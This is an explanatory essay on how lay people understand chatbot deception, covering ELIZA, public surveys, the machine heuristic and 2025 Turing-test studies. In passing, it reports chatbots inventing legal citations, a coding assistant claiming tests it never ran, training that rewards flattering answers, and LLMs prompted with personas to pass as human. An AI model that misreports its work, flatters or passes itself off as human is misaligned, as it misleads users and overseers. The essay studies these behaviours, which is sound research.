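# Lay mental models of machine deception and how they lag behind AI capabilities

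## Mental models, folk theories and machine deception

Most people who use a chatbot do not know how it works, but they act on some idea of what it is and what it could do to them. A mental model is a working idea like this, which a person uses to predict how a thing will behave. A folk theory is a mental model that many lay people share and have built from experience, hearsay and analogy. Folk theories about deceptive machines can miss something that machines already do, or lead people to expect a trick that is rare. The best-known early case is ELIZA, a conversation program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s.

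### ELIZA and its users

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program that ran on hand-written rules. When a user typed a sentence at a remote typewriter, the program scanned it for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one and tried its templates until one fitted. The template cut the sentence into pieces, and a second rule combined some of them with a stock phrase.

If a user types "I am worried about my brother", the sentence matches ELIZA's template of "I am" followed by any words. The program changes "my" to "your", puts "How long have you been" in front of the words after "I am", and replies "How long have you been worried about your brother?" The rule would work equally well on a nonsense word because it doesn't depend on what the words after "I am" mean. If the user then types "It seems that you ignore me", a template for "you" and "me" produces "What makes you think I ignore you?"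 If a sentence contains no keyword, the program replies with a filler such as "Please go on" or with a line it made earlier from a remark containing "my". The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried by then held about 50 keywords.

The keywords and rules sat in a separate file, called the script. The famous script, DOCTOR, made the program respond roughly like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects a patient's statements back. Weizenbaum chose the role because a psychiatrist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker supplies this assumption, along with the knowledge and insight they then credit to the other side.

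Weizenbaum wrote that some users were "very hard to convince" that the program was not human. A year later, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) told the now well-known story of his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room. In a 1976 book he made a much stronger claim, that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", a passage that Berry and Ciston (2024) quote in an essay on the secretary's identity. Later writers named this the ELIZA effect. Berry and Ciston cite the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who in 1995 described it as reading far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols that a computer has put together. It is a form of anthropomorphism,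 which means crediting a non-human thing with human traits such as feelings or intentions.

All this is weak evidence about what people believed. The 1966 paper does not give the number of users who were hard to convince. According to the 1967 paper, Weizenbaum also told new users to imagine a personal problem and pretend they were talking with a psychiatrist, so some of what looked like belief may have been role-playing. The printed sample conversation is not a raw record either. Berry and Ciston found earlier versions in the MIT archives, including one from March 1965 in which the user hopes to get along with her father instead of her mother. They wondered whether the women in the story were composites, though they later reported that they had very probably identified the secretary. Her request is ambiguous in any case, since a person might want privacy to write in a diary without holding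 any false belief about diaries.

Researchers also disagree about why the effect occurs. Weizenbaum called it delusion. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who experimented with ELIZA and a similar program called LYRIC between 1967 and 1969, thought that users were doing what people do in every conversation. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs this work from his archive. In Garfinkel's earlier experiments, people asked a "counsellor" yes-or-no questions about serious personal problems and received random answers. They made sense of the answers anyway, and often felt that they knew what the counsellor had in mind. On this account, ELIZA's users gave its replies their meaning. The analogy is imperfect, because Garfinkel's participants thought a human being was answering them and the secretary did not.

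In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) agrees with Garfinkel that the illusion comes from normal interpretation, which people cannot do without, and not from an abnormal error. Shrager also argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret machines. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper sketches such experiments, for example to find out what subjects come to believe about their partner when they know it is a machine, but he never ran them.

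The dispute matters in practice because explaining the program should correct users who are simply misinformed, but users who are applying a habit of conversation may respond to it socially even when they know exactly what it is. The second explanation fits the secretary better. It may also fit Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Eisenmann and colleagues note that commentators attributed his claim to the ELIZA effect and to a misunderstanding of the technology, which seems odd given that he worked on such systems professionally.

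### Finding out what people believe

Researchers cannot observe mental models directly, so they have to infer them, and the usual methods can all be misleading. In interviews, people explain in their own words how they think a chatbot produces an answer. This reveals ideas that researchers would not have thought to ask about, but the question may prompt people to form a theory on the spot. Surveys put fixed questions to thousands of people, who may not interpret the wording as researchers intended. For example, someone who agrees that "AI can lie" may mean only that it makes mistakes.

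Some researchers instead ask people for a metaphor for AI and sort the answers into groups such as assistants, machines or something unknown. Metaphors are quick to collect but hard to interpret, because "an assistant" could mean something helpful, something subordinate or something that reports to the boss.

The remaining method is to observe what people choose. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, a magazine article by researchers, describes their experiment in which participants estimated quantities and could use advice that ChatGPT had generated beforehand. Such studies measure how far people move toward the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, sees the advice "200" and settles on 160 has moved 60% of the way. Participants gave the chatbot's advice more weight than their own first estimates. They gave it even more weight when it came with an explanation or they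 could ask for one, and less when the explanation hinted that the advice was poor. These experiments record behaviour, which a survey cannot do, but they don't reveal the belief behind it, because a participant may follow a chatbot either out of trust in its knowledge or because they don't care about the question.

### What a large language model is

Today's chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce language. Its makers build a network containing billions of adjustable numbers and use a training procedure to set them, rather than writing conversational rules by hand.

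The procedure first gives the network a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. It then adjusts the network's numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of such steps, the network has learned grammar, many facts, and how people console, flatter and bargain with each other. Its makers then train it on examples of good answers. They also have it produce its own answers, which human raters, other models or automatic checks score, and they adjust the numbers again to make high-scoring answers more likely. High scores usually go to good answers, but an answer can also score well merely because it pleased the rater, and training then makes the network more likely to give answers that please.

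A chatbot's software passes the conversation so far to the model, which produces a reply one token at a time. Many chatbots can also search the web or operate other programs. ELIZA, by contrast, discarded nearly everything a user typed. In 2024, Shrager wrote that LLMs were essentially as lost as ELIZA once a conversation took a new direction or referred back to something earlier. Current models routinely handle both, so even an expert's mental model can go out of date.

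A model normally receives text before the user's first message. In that text, the chatbot's maker or an operator (a business that builds its own product on the model) can specify a name to use, a tone, subjects to avoid or goods to recommend. The user usually does not see these instructions. A maker can also train such behaviour into the model. Because instructions vary, two chatbots that run on the same model may act quite differently, and a user who asks what "the AI" is trying to achieve may need to know what an operator asked for.

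### Five things a machine can do to a person's beliefs

Machine deception occurs when a machine causes people to hold false beliefs, with or without intent. Whether ordinary people would call this lying is a separate question. The term covers several quite different kinds of deception, and a person who is on guard against one can still be vulnerable to another.

A machine can pass as human. Weizenbaum, for example, struggled to convince some users that ELIZA was not a person. A machine can also state falsehoods to people who know it is a machine. A chatbot asked for a legal precedent might give the name and date of a ruling that no court made.

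Persuasion is harder to classify because it can rely entirely on true statements. A mattress seller's chatbot might mention every good review and none of the bad ones. Each sentence would be accurate, but the customer would still end up with a false picture of the mattress. If the chatbot instead changed the customer's mind with a fair account, it would be persuading without deceiving.

A machine can simulate feeling. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation with ELIZA, the user mentions being depressed, and the program replies that it is sorry to hear it. ELIZA produced that sentence by applying a keyword rule and felt no sorrow. It is less clear whether an LLM could have anything like a feeling, but its training on human writing would lead it to express sympathy either way.

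Lastly, a machine can misreport its own actions. A coding assistant may report that it has tested a program when it ran no test. This matters more as people hand over whole tasks, because they then often look only at the machine's report. Eisenmann and colleagues reproduce transcripts that contain a mild early parallel, in which Garfinkel typed "Well" and a row of dots, and LYRIC answered that it understood perfectly.

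Weizenbaum's secretary knew ELIZA was a program, so she could not have mistaken it for a person. That knowledge did not obviously protect her against simulated sympathy, and it would not help her recognize a false report of a test.

### Measuring detection and confidence

Weizenbaum half-jokingly proposed a measure in a 1962 article that Shrager quotes. He wrote that an AI programmer sets out to fool people, so the programmer's success is the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by the time they take to catch on. The formula leaves out the opposite error, mistaking a human for a machine, which modern measures also count.

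Take an invented case. A judge reads 200 messages, 100 from a machine and 100 from people, and labels each one.

| | Judge answers "machine" | Judge answers "human" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 machine messages | 80 | 20 |
| 100 human messages | 40 | 60 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, here 80 plus 60 out of 200, or 70%. It means little without a comparison to chance. Someone who flipped a coin for every message would average 100 correct answers and get between about 86 and 114 right 95% of the time, so 140 is clearly better than guessing.

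But accuracy also depends on the mixture of messages. If the same judge, with the same habits, sees 180 machine messages and 20 human ones, they will identify 144 of the machine messages and 12 of the human ones correctly, which raises their accuracy to 78% with no gain in skill. A person who answers "machine" every time would score 90% on that set without distinguishing between the two at all.

The discriminability index, written d′ ("d-prime"), avoids this problem. It uses the hit rate, here the 80% of machine messages that the judge caught, and the false-alarm rate, the 40% of human messages that the judge wrongly called machine. The formula is

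d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Since z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.40) about −0.25, the judge's d′ is 0.84 + 0.25, or 1.09. It stays at 1.09 for both sets of messages. A d′ of zero means no ability to tell the two apart, and a negative value means that the judge tends to get them the wrong way round. The index assumes that the impressions which machine and human messages make on a judge follow bell curves of equal width, which is only ever roughly true.

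Calibration is how well a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose the judge was 90% sure of 100 answers in the original set and got 75 right, and was 60% sure of the other 100 and got 65 right. Average confidence was 75% and accuracy was 70%, so the judge seems almost well calibrated overall. But the judge was overconfident by 15 points on the answers they were surest of, which are the ones a person is least likely to check further.

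These measures only work when there is a right answer. In studies of persuasion there often is none, so researchers compare the opinions of people who talked with the machine to those of similar people who did not.

A good test score also doesn't show what a person does outside the test. A shopper may know that a business can instruct its chatbot to favour certain goods, but believe that this particular chatbot is neutral or that the steering works only on other people. Someone who accepts that the steering could work on them may still buy the first thing the chatbot suggests, because comparing prices takes time. Researchers therefore need to ask separately whether people know of a capability, believe that it applies to them and act on it. These can also have separate lags, a lag being the time between a capability becoming available and a stated share of the public knowing of it, believing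 it applies to them or acting on it. They don't always come in that order. Many shoppers compared prices long before chatbots existed, and a researcher who counted that habit as awareness of AI would overstate what the public knows.

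## The belief that a chatbot looks its answers up

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults how AI chatbots work. Most people (86%) correctly said that a chatbot writes and answers questions with text, but far fewer knew what happens after someone types a question. The figures below come from *How do people think AI works?* (2026), which reanalyzes the survey's public dataset and appeared on the blog of Punya Mishra, an education researcher.

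| What the chatbot is doing | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person writes in the background | 6% |

Among regular users, 27% chose next-word guessing, which counted as the correct answer, and 44% chose the database. They did no better than everyone else. Using a chatbot alone gives people little chance to learn how it works, because a reply looks much the same however the machine produced it.

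Some of the 28% probably guessed correctly by luck. The four shares add up to 100%, which leaves no room for "don't know", and 42% of the sample had never used a chatbot. But if the people with no idea had spread themselves evenly over the four options, a quarter of them would have chosen the hidden writer, and only 6% of the sample did. So at most 24% of the sample guessed blindly, and they account for at most 6 of the 28 points. People who ruled out the hidden writer and guessed among the other three options could account for more.

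The survey also asked what "hallucination", the usual term for an AI's false statements, means, and only 51% of Americans surveyed answered correctly. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. The 51% figure may understate how many people know that chatbots make things up, because someone who had caught a chatbot inventing a book but had never heard the term could easily get the question wrong.

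Mishra warns in a blog post that people who think a chatbot looks its answers up in a database are likely to trust those answers too much. That is plausible, but the survey figures do not show it, and Americans say they are wary. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 76% said they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever, though 51% said they used AI for research.

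### Chatbots that do search

The survey's answer key also needs checking. In April 2025 the computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting on an earlier poll by Quinnipiac University (2025), said that LLMs such as ChatGPT and Copilot "are text generators, not search engines". This is true of the model, but it leaves out part of the product. Microsoft's Copilot can run a Bing search and add material from the results to the text that the model receives, and the model then writes its reply from that material. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

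For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students at a London university use Copilot inside a web browser. The students' most common idea was that Copilot ran a web search and summarised the results, which the researchers called "surprisingly close" to how it works. Copilot had displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while they waited. Someone who saw such a message and then took the Searchlight survey might reasonably have chosen the database, since no option mentioned searching the web.

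The mistake in that option is the word "exact". One of the 20 participants asked Copilot for the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and got a plausible list with a link beside it. The link led to Sage & Thyme, a training course on how to talk with someone in distress. The participant still thought the list was correct because it sounded logical, but began to have doubts. Most participants did not open the link because they took its presence as enough. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study from a research centre on news and technology, also found that people treat linked sources as an assurance of accuracy.

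So the survey groups together people who imagine a store of ready answers and people who have noticed that chatbots search. It would be more useful to ask people what they expect a chatbot to do, for example whether it will give the same answer to the same question tomorrow. Seymour and colleagues' participants commonly thought Copilot would, provided that its sources had not changed. But the software usually picks each token partly at random from the likely ones, so the answer can change even if the sources stay the same.

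Search also exposes chatbots to unreliable web pages. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) notes that what a chatbot retrieves depends on the quality of online content and on how the user frames the question, and cites evidence that Russian disinformation has reached Western chatbots this way. Many of the Copilot users said they would check the answer in a search engine, but that may turn up the same pages.

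### Where the theories come from

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study how laypeople explain chatbots to themselves. It found that people build their theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", by trying a chatbot and working out what its behaviour means, and by comparing it to familiar objects. These theories then shape how people use chatbots.

The term "machine learning" can mislead people into thinking that a chatbot learns from the person using it. In *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the psychologist Zhicheng Lin explains that a model's internal numbers stay fixed while people use it. A chatbot may seem to learn because the software feeds the conversation so far back into the model, or because the product keeps notes and logs outside the model. The company may use those logs to train a later model, but correcting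 a chatbot's error today does not teach it anything that will help the next user.

Trial and error works badly for a different reason. People who blame their own wording for a poor answer can keep almost any theory, because they never treat the failure as evidence against it. The Copilot users often did this, and they had developed contradictory rules for writing requests. Some wrote as much detail as possible, while others kept requests short because they thought Copilot missed details in long ones.

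Thinking of Copilot as a search engine served them better in one respect. It led them to suspect that advertisers might pay to have their links appear in its answers, as they do in web search. They had no evidence that this was happening, but a company could do it, and knowing about sponsored results elsewhere was enough to put them on guard.

Wrong ideas about chatbots appear in people's conversations with them as well as in interviews. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found at least one possible misconception about what the assistant could do in 450 of 754 conversations about programming. The researchers had first used an automated filter to pick out likely cases, so the result does not show that 60% of users are confused.

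### What each theory leads people to expect

The pollsters did not ask what people would expect a chatbot to do to them, but we can work out what each of the four answers would imply for someone who believed it.

| If a chatbot is… | False answers are… | Flattery is… | Persuasion is… |
|---|---|---|---|
| a database | bad entries, the same for everyone; a missing entry gives no answer | impossible, since a record does not change with the reader | at most a matter of which entries come first |
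| a script | somebody's mistake or decision | a stock compliment that every user gets | a fixed sales pitch |
| a hidden person | ignorance, carelessness or lies | a sign that the person likes the user or wants something | deliberate, and limited by the person's time |
| autocomplete | possible anywhere, however fluent the sentence | a common phrase with nothing behind it | an accident, since the machine has no aim |

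The database idea is the worst guide to false answers. If a lawyer searches a database for a ruling that does not exist, the search returns nothing, whereas a chatbot may invent the ruling. Lin gives the example of *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit that exposed case citations an AI had fabricated. The autocomplete idea is the best guide, because someone who holds it has no reason to treat a well-formed citation as a sign that the case is real.

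The theory also affects how an odd answer feels. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), which found that users with a background in computing or a lot of practice read a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on. Novices read it as something the machine had chosen to do, and found it uncanny. The novices' reading is closer to the belief that a person is hidden in the machine than to the belief that it is a database, even though few people say they believe in a hidden person.

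Imagining a hidden person behind the chatbot prepares users for flattery better than imagining a database, because they will expect a person eager to be liked to agree with them. Seymour and colleagues cite research in which search tools built on LLMs amplified users' existing biases more than ordinary web search did, even when users phrased their questions neutrally. Training can also reward answers that please the rater. A user who thinks of the chatbot as a reference book will take its agreement as confirmation.

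The belief that replies are scripted is out of date, but it draws attention to the company behind the chatbot. The Copilot users assumed that Microsoft's product would favour Microsoft's own pages, and one called this "just basic business". Lin describes more extensive control over DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose makers trained it under state-mandated constraints. In the official app, separate filters also interrupt or overwrite replies on politically sensitive topics. People who believe in scripts would be right to suspect the company's influence there, but they would mistakenly expect every user to get the same words. The model can tailor its argument to each user, and no employee needs to have written or even seen the result.

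Each of the four theories therefore fails in some cases, but a theory that is wrong about how a chatbot works can still be a useful warning. The answer that earned a point in the survey is the best warning about false statements but a poor one about persuasion.

### Why false answers sound confident

People often take hesitation in conversation as a sign that the speaker is unsure. A model has learned from its training text how a confident expert writes, and it can write that way whether or not it has learned the fact in question. Most people's defences against false information also assume a source with beliefs and motives. *New sources of inaccuracy* argues that fact-checking and similar remedies often rely on the same assumption, which makes them poorly suited to a model's errors.

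Training can make guessing worse. Suppose that a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while an admission of ignorance earns none, so training for high scores will favour the guess. If the grader instead takes away *c* points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns

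*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

on average. This is better than nothing only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of three points, the threshold is 75%.

If two makers score their models differently, one model may therefore guess at almost anything while the other often declines to answer.

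Two models might each answer 600 of 1,000 hard questions correctly. If the first guesses on half of the remaining 400, it gives 200 false answers. If the second guesses on 5% of them, it gives 20. Real models also differ in how much they know, so the rate of guessing alone does not show which one gives the most false answers.

Token prediction alone does not determine how often a chatbot guesses. Someone who has learned how far to trust AI from months of using one product may therefore be badly wrong about the next, even though the two chat windows look almost the same.

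### "It only predicts words"

Popular Science's *The logic behind AI chatbots like ChatGPT is surprisingly basic* gives the usual explanation. Asked "How are you?", a chatbot produces "I'm" and then "good", because most people on the web reply that way. This explanation is sound for small talk but becomes misleading when people conclude that the machine can do nothing more difficult. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =" reliably, a system has to multiply. Yoon Kim, an MIT researcher, says in the same article that predicting the likeliest response takes "incredibly sophisticated knowledge" of language and the world.

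Lin's paper is about slogans like this one. He argues that experts hold folk theories about LLMs too, and that each contains some truth that people have stretched into an account of the whole system. He lists six misconceptions:

- LLMs are just autocomplete. Next-word prediction describes how developers first train a model, but a finished product may also search, run programs and act on the results. Lin cites an older system called GeneGPT, which scored 0.83 on a set of genetics tasks when it could query scientific databases. Models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.
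- LLMs give the average of the internet. A model learns a whole range of possible continuations, and bland replies usually reflect how a company has set up its product.
- LLMs just memorise their training data. They do repeat some passages word for word, but most of their output recombines patterns from many sources. This is the expert's version of the database.
- LLMs remember everything about a user, or nothing. The answer depends on what the product stores outside the model.
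- Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core. It actually changes the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge and skills, though companies may add separate filters as well.
- LLMs think like humans, or understand nothing at all. Lin says that both views confuse what a system can do with whether it has a mind.

The last of these is the most contentious. Lin states flatly that current systems lack human-like understanding, unified beliefs and consciousness, but concludes that his framework does not settle whether they understand or have agency. The second position is easier to defend and is enough for an ordinary user, because a chatbot can talk someone into a bad pension whether or not it has agency.

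The autocomplete theory, that a chatbot "only predicts words", may lead a person to infer that the chatbot's words can't influence them. That doesn't follow from how a chatbot works, since advertisements are also only words and pictures and still persuade people to buy things.

### The machine heuristic and a friendly voice

People may decide what to believe by using a heuristic, a mental rule of thumb, instead of a theory. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described the machine heuristic in 2008, using the example of a machine that chooses news stories. People may assume, he wrote, that "it must be objective in its selection and free from ideological bias" (quoted in Waddell, 2025, *The effects of AI attribution, source priming and story topic*). *Machine heuristic* (2024) treats the idea more broadly, as a shortcut that people apply to automated systems because they assume that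 machines perform better. Across three surveys with 1,129 participants in all, the paper developed a scale to measure the heuristic and found six groups of labels for machines that indicate how strongly a person holds it. The groups include "expert", "efficient" and "fair", but also "rigid" and "superfluous".

There is also a negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgments and cannot detect emotions. This belief may protect people from taking a chatbot's advice too seriously. In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational style weakens it.

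*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State University news article, describes a study in which researchers told 477 people online that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants then rated the chatbot's credibility. Those who received the more conversational version trusted it more, even when the claim was absurd.

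The experiment also varied how people could check the answer. Some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a verification button before going on, some could click it if they wished, and some had neither. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it.

People who chose to check may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the condition in which everyone had to click is better evidence that checking itself lowers trust. Because the assistant gave only false information, the experiment cannot show whether the button helped people tell true answers from false ones or just made them doubt whatever they had read. The difference matters because a person who doubts everything will also reject good medical advice.

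The reason the friendly style worked is less certain. The published paper says that the style suppressed the negative machine heuristic. In an earlier conference abstract with the same design and number of participants, Liao and Sundar instead credited social presence, the feeling of being with someone. They also reported that checking weakened the positive machine heuristic and a belief in "Magical AI". Both versions report the effects of style and of checking, so those effects are better supported than either explanation.

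### Explaining the machine

Correcting this belief by teaching people how chatbots work turns out to be hard. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 61 people with no formal AI training, most of whom used generative AI several times a week. Each participant spent part of an hour-long session using one of two interactive tools that show how a language model produces text. They then took a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25%. One group averaged 57% and the other 67%, a difference too uncertain to show that either tool taught more. The study had no test beforehand, so it is unclear how much participants learned from the tools.

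The lower-scoring group did especially badly on the difference between text a model produced and text it retrieved, and between a confident model and a correct one. These are close to the two points that gave people trouble in the Searchlight survey. Participants rated their understanding of these two distinctions about as highly as their understanding of everything else.

A better description of the machine does not necessarily change how people use its answers, either. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports experiments in which people saw different messages about what LLMs are. Presenting LLMs as companions may have led people to credit them with more mental capacities, and presenting them as machines may have made people rely less on inconsistent answers. But people's reliance on the answers generally changed little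 with the message they saw.

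## Telling a machine from a person in the 2025 Turing test

Most people in the experiments described so far knew they were dealing with a chatbot. On a dating site or in a comment thread, people may have only the messages to go by. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) measured how well people can pick out the machine from messages alone. They first released their results in 2025. Their judges also gave a reason for each decision, so the study provides evidence of how people expect a human or a machine to write.

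### The test and its results

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with two witnesses, one human and one machine, and both try to convince the judge that they are the human. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell which is which. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that the figures sometimes quoted as the pass mark, five minutes and 70% accuracy, come from a separate prediction Turing made about machines of around the year 2000.

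Researchers often run a simpler version of the Turing test in which the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is human. In one such game, more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats and identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of games against a bot. Scores like these depend partly on how readily a player answers "human". In the three-party version, the judge knows that exactly one witness is human, so a judge who guesses will be right about half the time, whatever their habits.

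Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen, wrote the first message in each chat, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. Messages could not exceed 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies to imitate the time a person takes. The researchers analysed 1,023 rounds, in which the median chat had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

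The machines were three LLMs (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1) and ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s. In some games the LLM had instructions to play a character, or persona. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Online workers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
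| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges usually identified ELIZA as the machine, so they were paying enough attention to catch a weak one. They could not reliably tell LLaMa-3.1 with the persona from a person. They chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person in nearly three out of four games, which is much worse than guessing.

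Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If they had noticed no difference between it and a person, they would have picked each about half the time, so they did notice something but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges compare each witness with their internal models of how people and AI behave. A machine can therefore beat a real person by fitting the judge's idea of a human better than the person does.

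The students did better than the online workers against every machine. They may have benefited from what they shared with the human witnesses, such as slang and knowledge of where to eat lunch on campus. Even so, they usually judged GPT-4.5 with the persona, rather than a fellow student, to be the human.

### Why the persona mattered

Every LLM was told that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and was given the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona versions were also told to respond as a young, fairly introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. This addition doubled GPT-4.5's success, although the model had the same abilities in both versions. Without a persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen commented that the models can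 appear human-like but may be less able to "figure out what it would take" to do so.

Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, found a similar effect using GPT-4o alone. They asked 50 people to read transcripts of two-party chats. Readers took the model for a human 30% of the time when it was instructed to persuade the judge but given no character, and 84% of the time when it was instructed to write informally and make spelling and grammar mistakes. The same readers recognized real people as human only 73% of the time.

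GPT-4.5 achieved its 73% win rate after Jones and Bergen had set it up to deceive. They chose the persona and the models after trying five sets of instructions on seven LLMs, and the human witnesses had no comparable coaching. A person might also win more often after being told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. But a fraudster can test instructions as the researchers did, so the best-performing version is the relevant one for judging what people may face.

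The LLM was still detectable when it had a persona. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) ran automated judges on 557 pairs of chats from the experiment. GPTZero, a commercial detector that uses the statistical patterns of LLM text, picked the human in 89% of pairs, and the persona made little difference to its accuracy. Human judges had been right in 69% of these pairs when the LLM had no persona and 40% when it had one. The persona also misled other LLMs acting as judges, with Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy falling from 96% to 59%.

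GPTZero identified ELIZA as the machine in only 59% of pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so every time. A detector trained on the statistical patterns of LLM text can miss a machine that generates text differently, even if a reader would find it obvious.

### What the judges asked and noticed

Judges made small talk in 61% of games, for example about the witness's day or job. They probed social and emotional qualities such as opinions, humour and feelings in 50%, and asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had expected questions about subjects like chess and arithmetic.

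These choices make sense if people think of a machine as knowledgeable but socially inept. That was a reasonable view of most earlier computers, but LLMs learn from vast amounts of writing about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind. Questions about human experiences and the weather were among the least effective. Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the machine's instructions. Few judges did either, and those who did may already have been more skilled, so it isn't clear that teaching these tricks would help other judges.

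Being able to choose the questions did not seem to help judges much in general. In Rathi and colleagues' study, people who only read the transcripts were right 60% of the time, and the judges who had held the conversations were right 64% of the time. The difference could be due to chance.

Judges most often justified their verdicts by the witness's style of writing (27%) or by how the conversation flowed (23%). They took a typo or a smooth exchange as a sign of a human. Some judges said only that they "can just tell". Judges were most accurate when they cited how directly the witness handled questions, or something the witness did not know. One judge chose the human because "they didn't know something that any AI should know". This cue stops working once someone instructs a machine to feign ignorance.

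Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic, or because they did not think an AI would be so rude. ELIZA's rules had simply produced replies that sounded that way. The judges expected an AI to be polite and helpful, so a machine that was neither could pass for a person.

The same expectations also lead judges to mistake real people for machines. Rathi and colleagues reproduce two chats in which the judge was 100% confident and wrong. In one, the judge decided that a human was a machine, partly because the judge thought nobody would bring chips and guacamole to a Friendsgiving dinner. In the other, the judge took GPT-4o for a human because it used "hbu" and "prob". Across the live chats, judges mistook 29% of the human witnesses for machines, so advice to be more suspicious could easily lead to more false accusations.

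### When experience helps

In Jones and Bergen's study, people who knew more about LLMs or used chatbots more often were not consistently better judges, and age made no consistent difference. Students who thought they had done well tended to have done better, but this was not true of the online workers.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, seem to have found the opposite. They paid nine freelancers to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half written by journalists and half by LLMs given the same titles. The four freelancers who never used LLMs, or used them only for tasks other than writing, caught 57% of the machine-written articles but also wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. Their average confidence was still about 4 out of 5. The other five, who often used LLMs for writing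 or editing, caught 93% of the machine-written articles and rarely flagged a human one. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

The non-experts took any unusual or "fancy" word and any neutral tone as a sign of a machine, and they thought humans made fewer grammatical mistakes than machines. The experts knew which words LLMs overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed when examples always came in threes and when everyone in an article spoke the same way. One expert noticed recurring names, and an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the articles by GPT-4o.

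Even so, one of the five caught only 17% of the articles by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, because its contractions and slang seemed human. The same cue had misled many judges in the Turing tests. When the researchers gave o1-Pro a list of the experts' clues and told it to avoid them, this reader caught none of the resulting articles, though the other four still caught most of them.

Both sets of results can be right, because they concern different kinds of experience. Jones and Bergen asked how often people used chatbots, while Russell and colleagues' experts regularly worked on machine-written prose. Editing such prose requires close attention to its wording, which someone asking a chatbot for a recipe may not give. The freelancers who used LLMs for other purposes did no better than those who never used them, although with only four people in that group, this is weak evidence.

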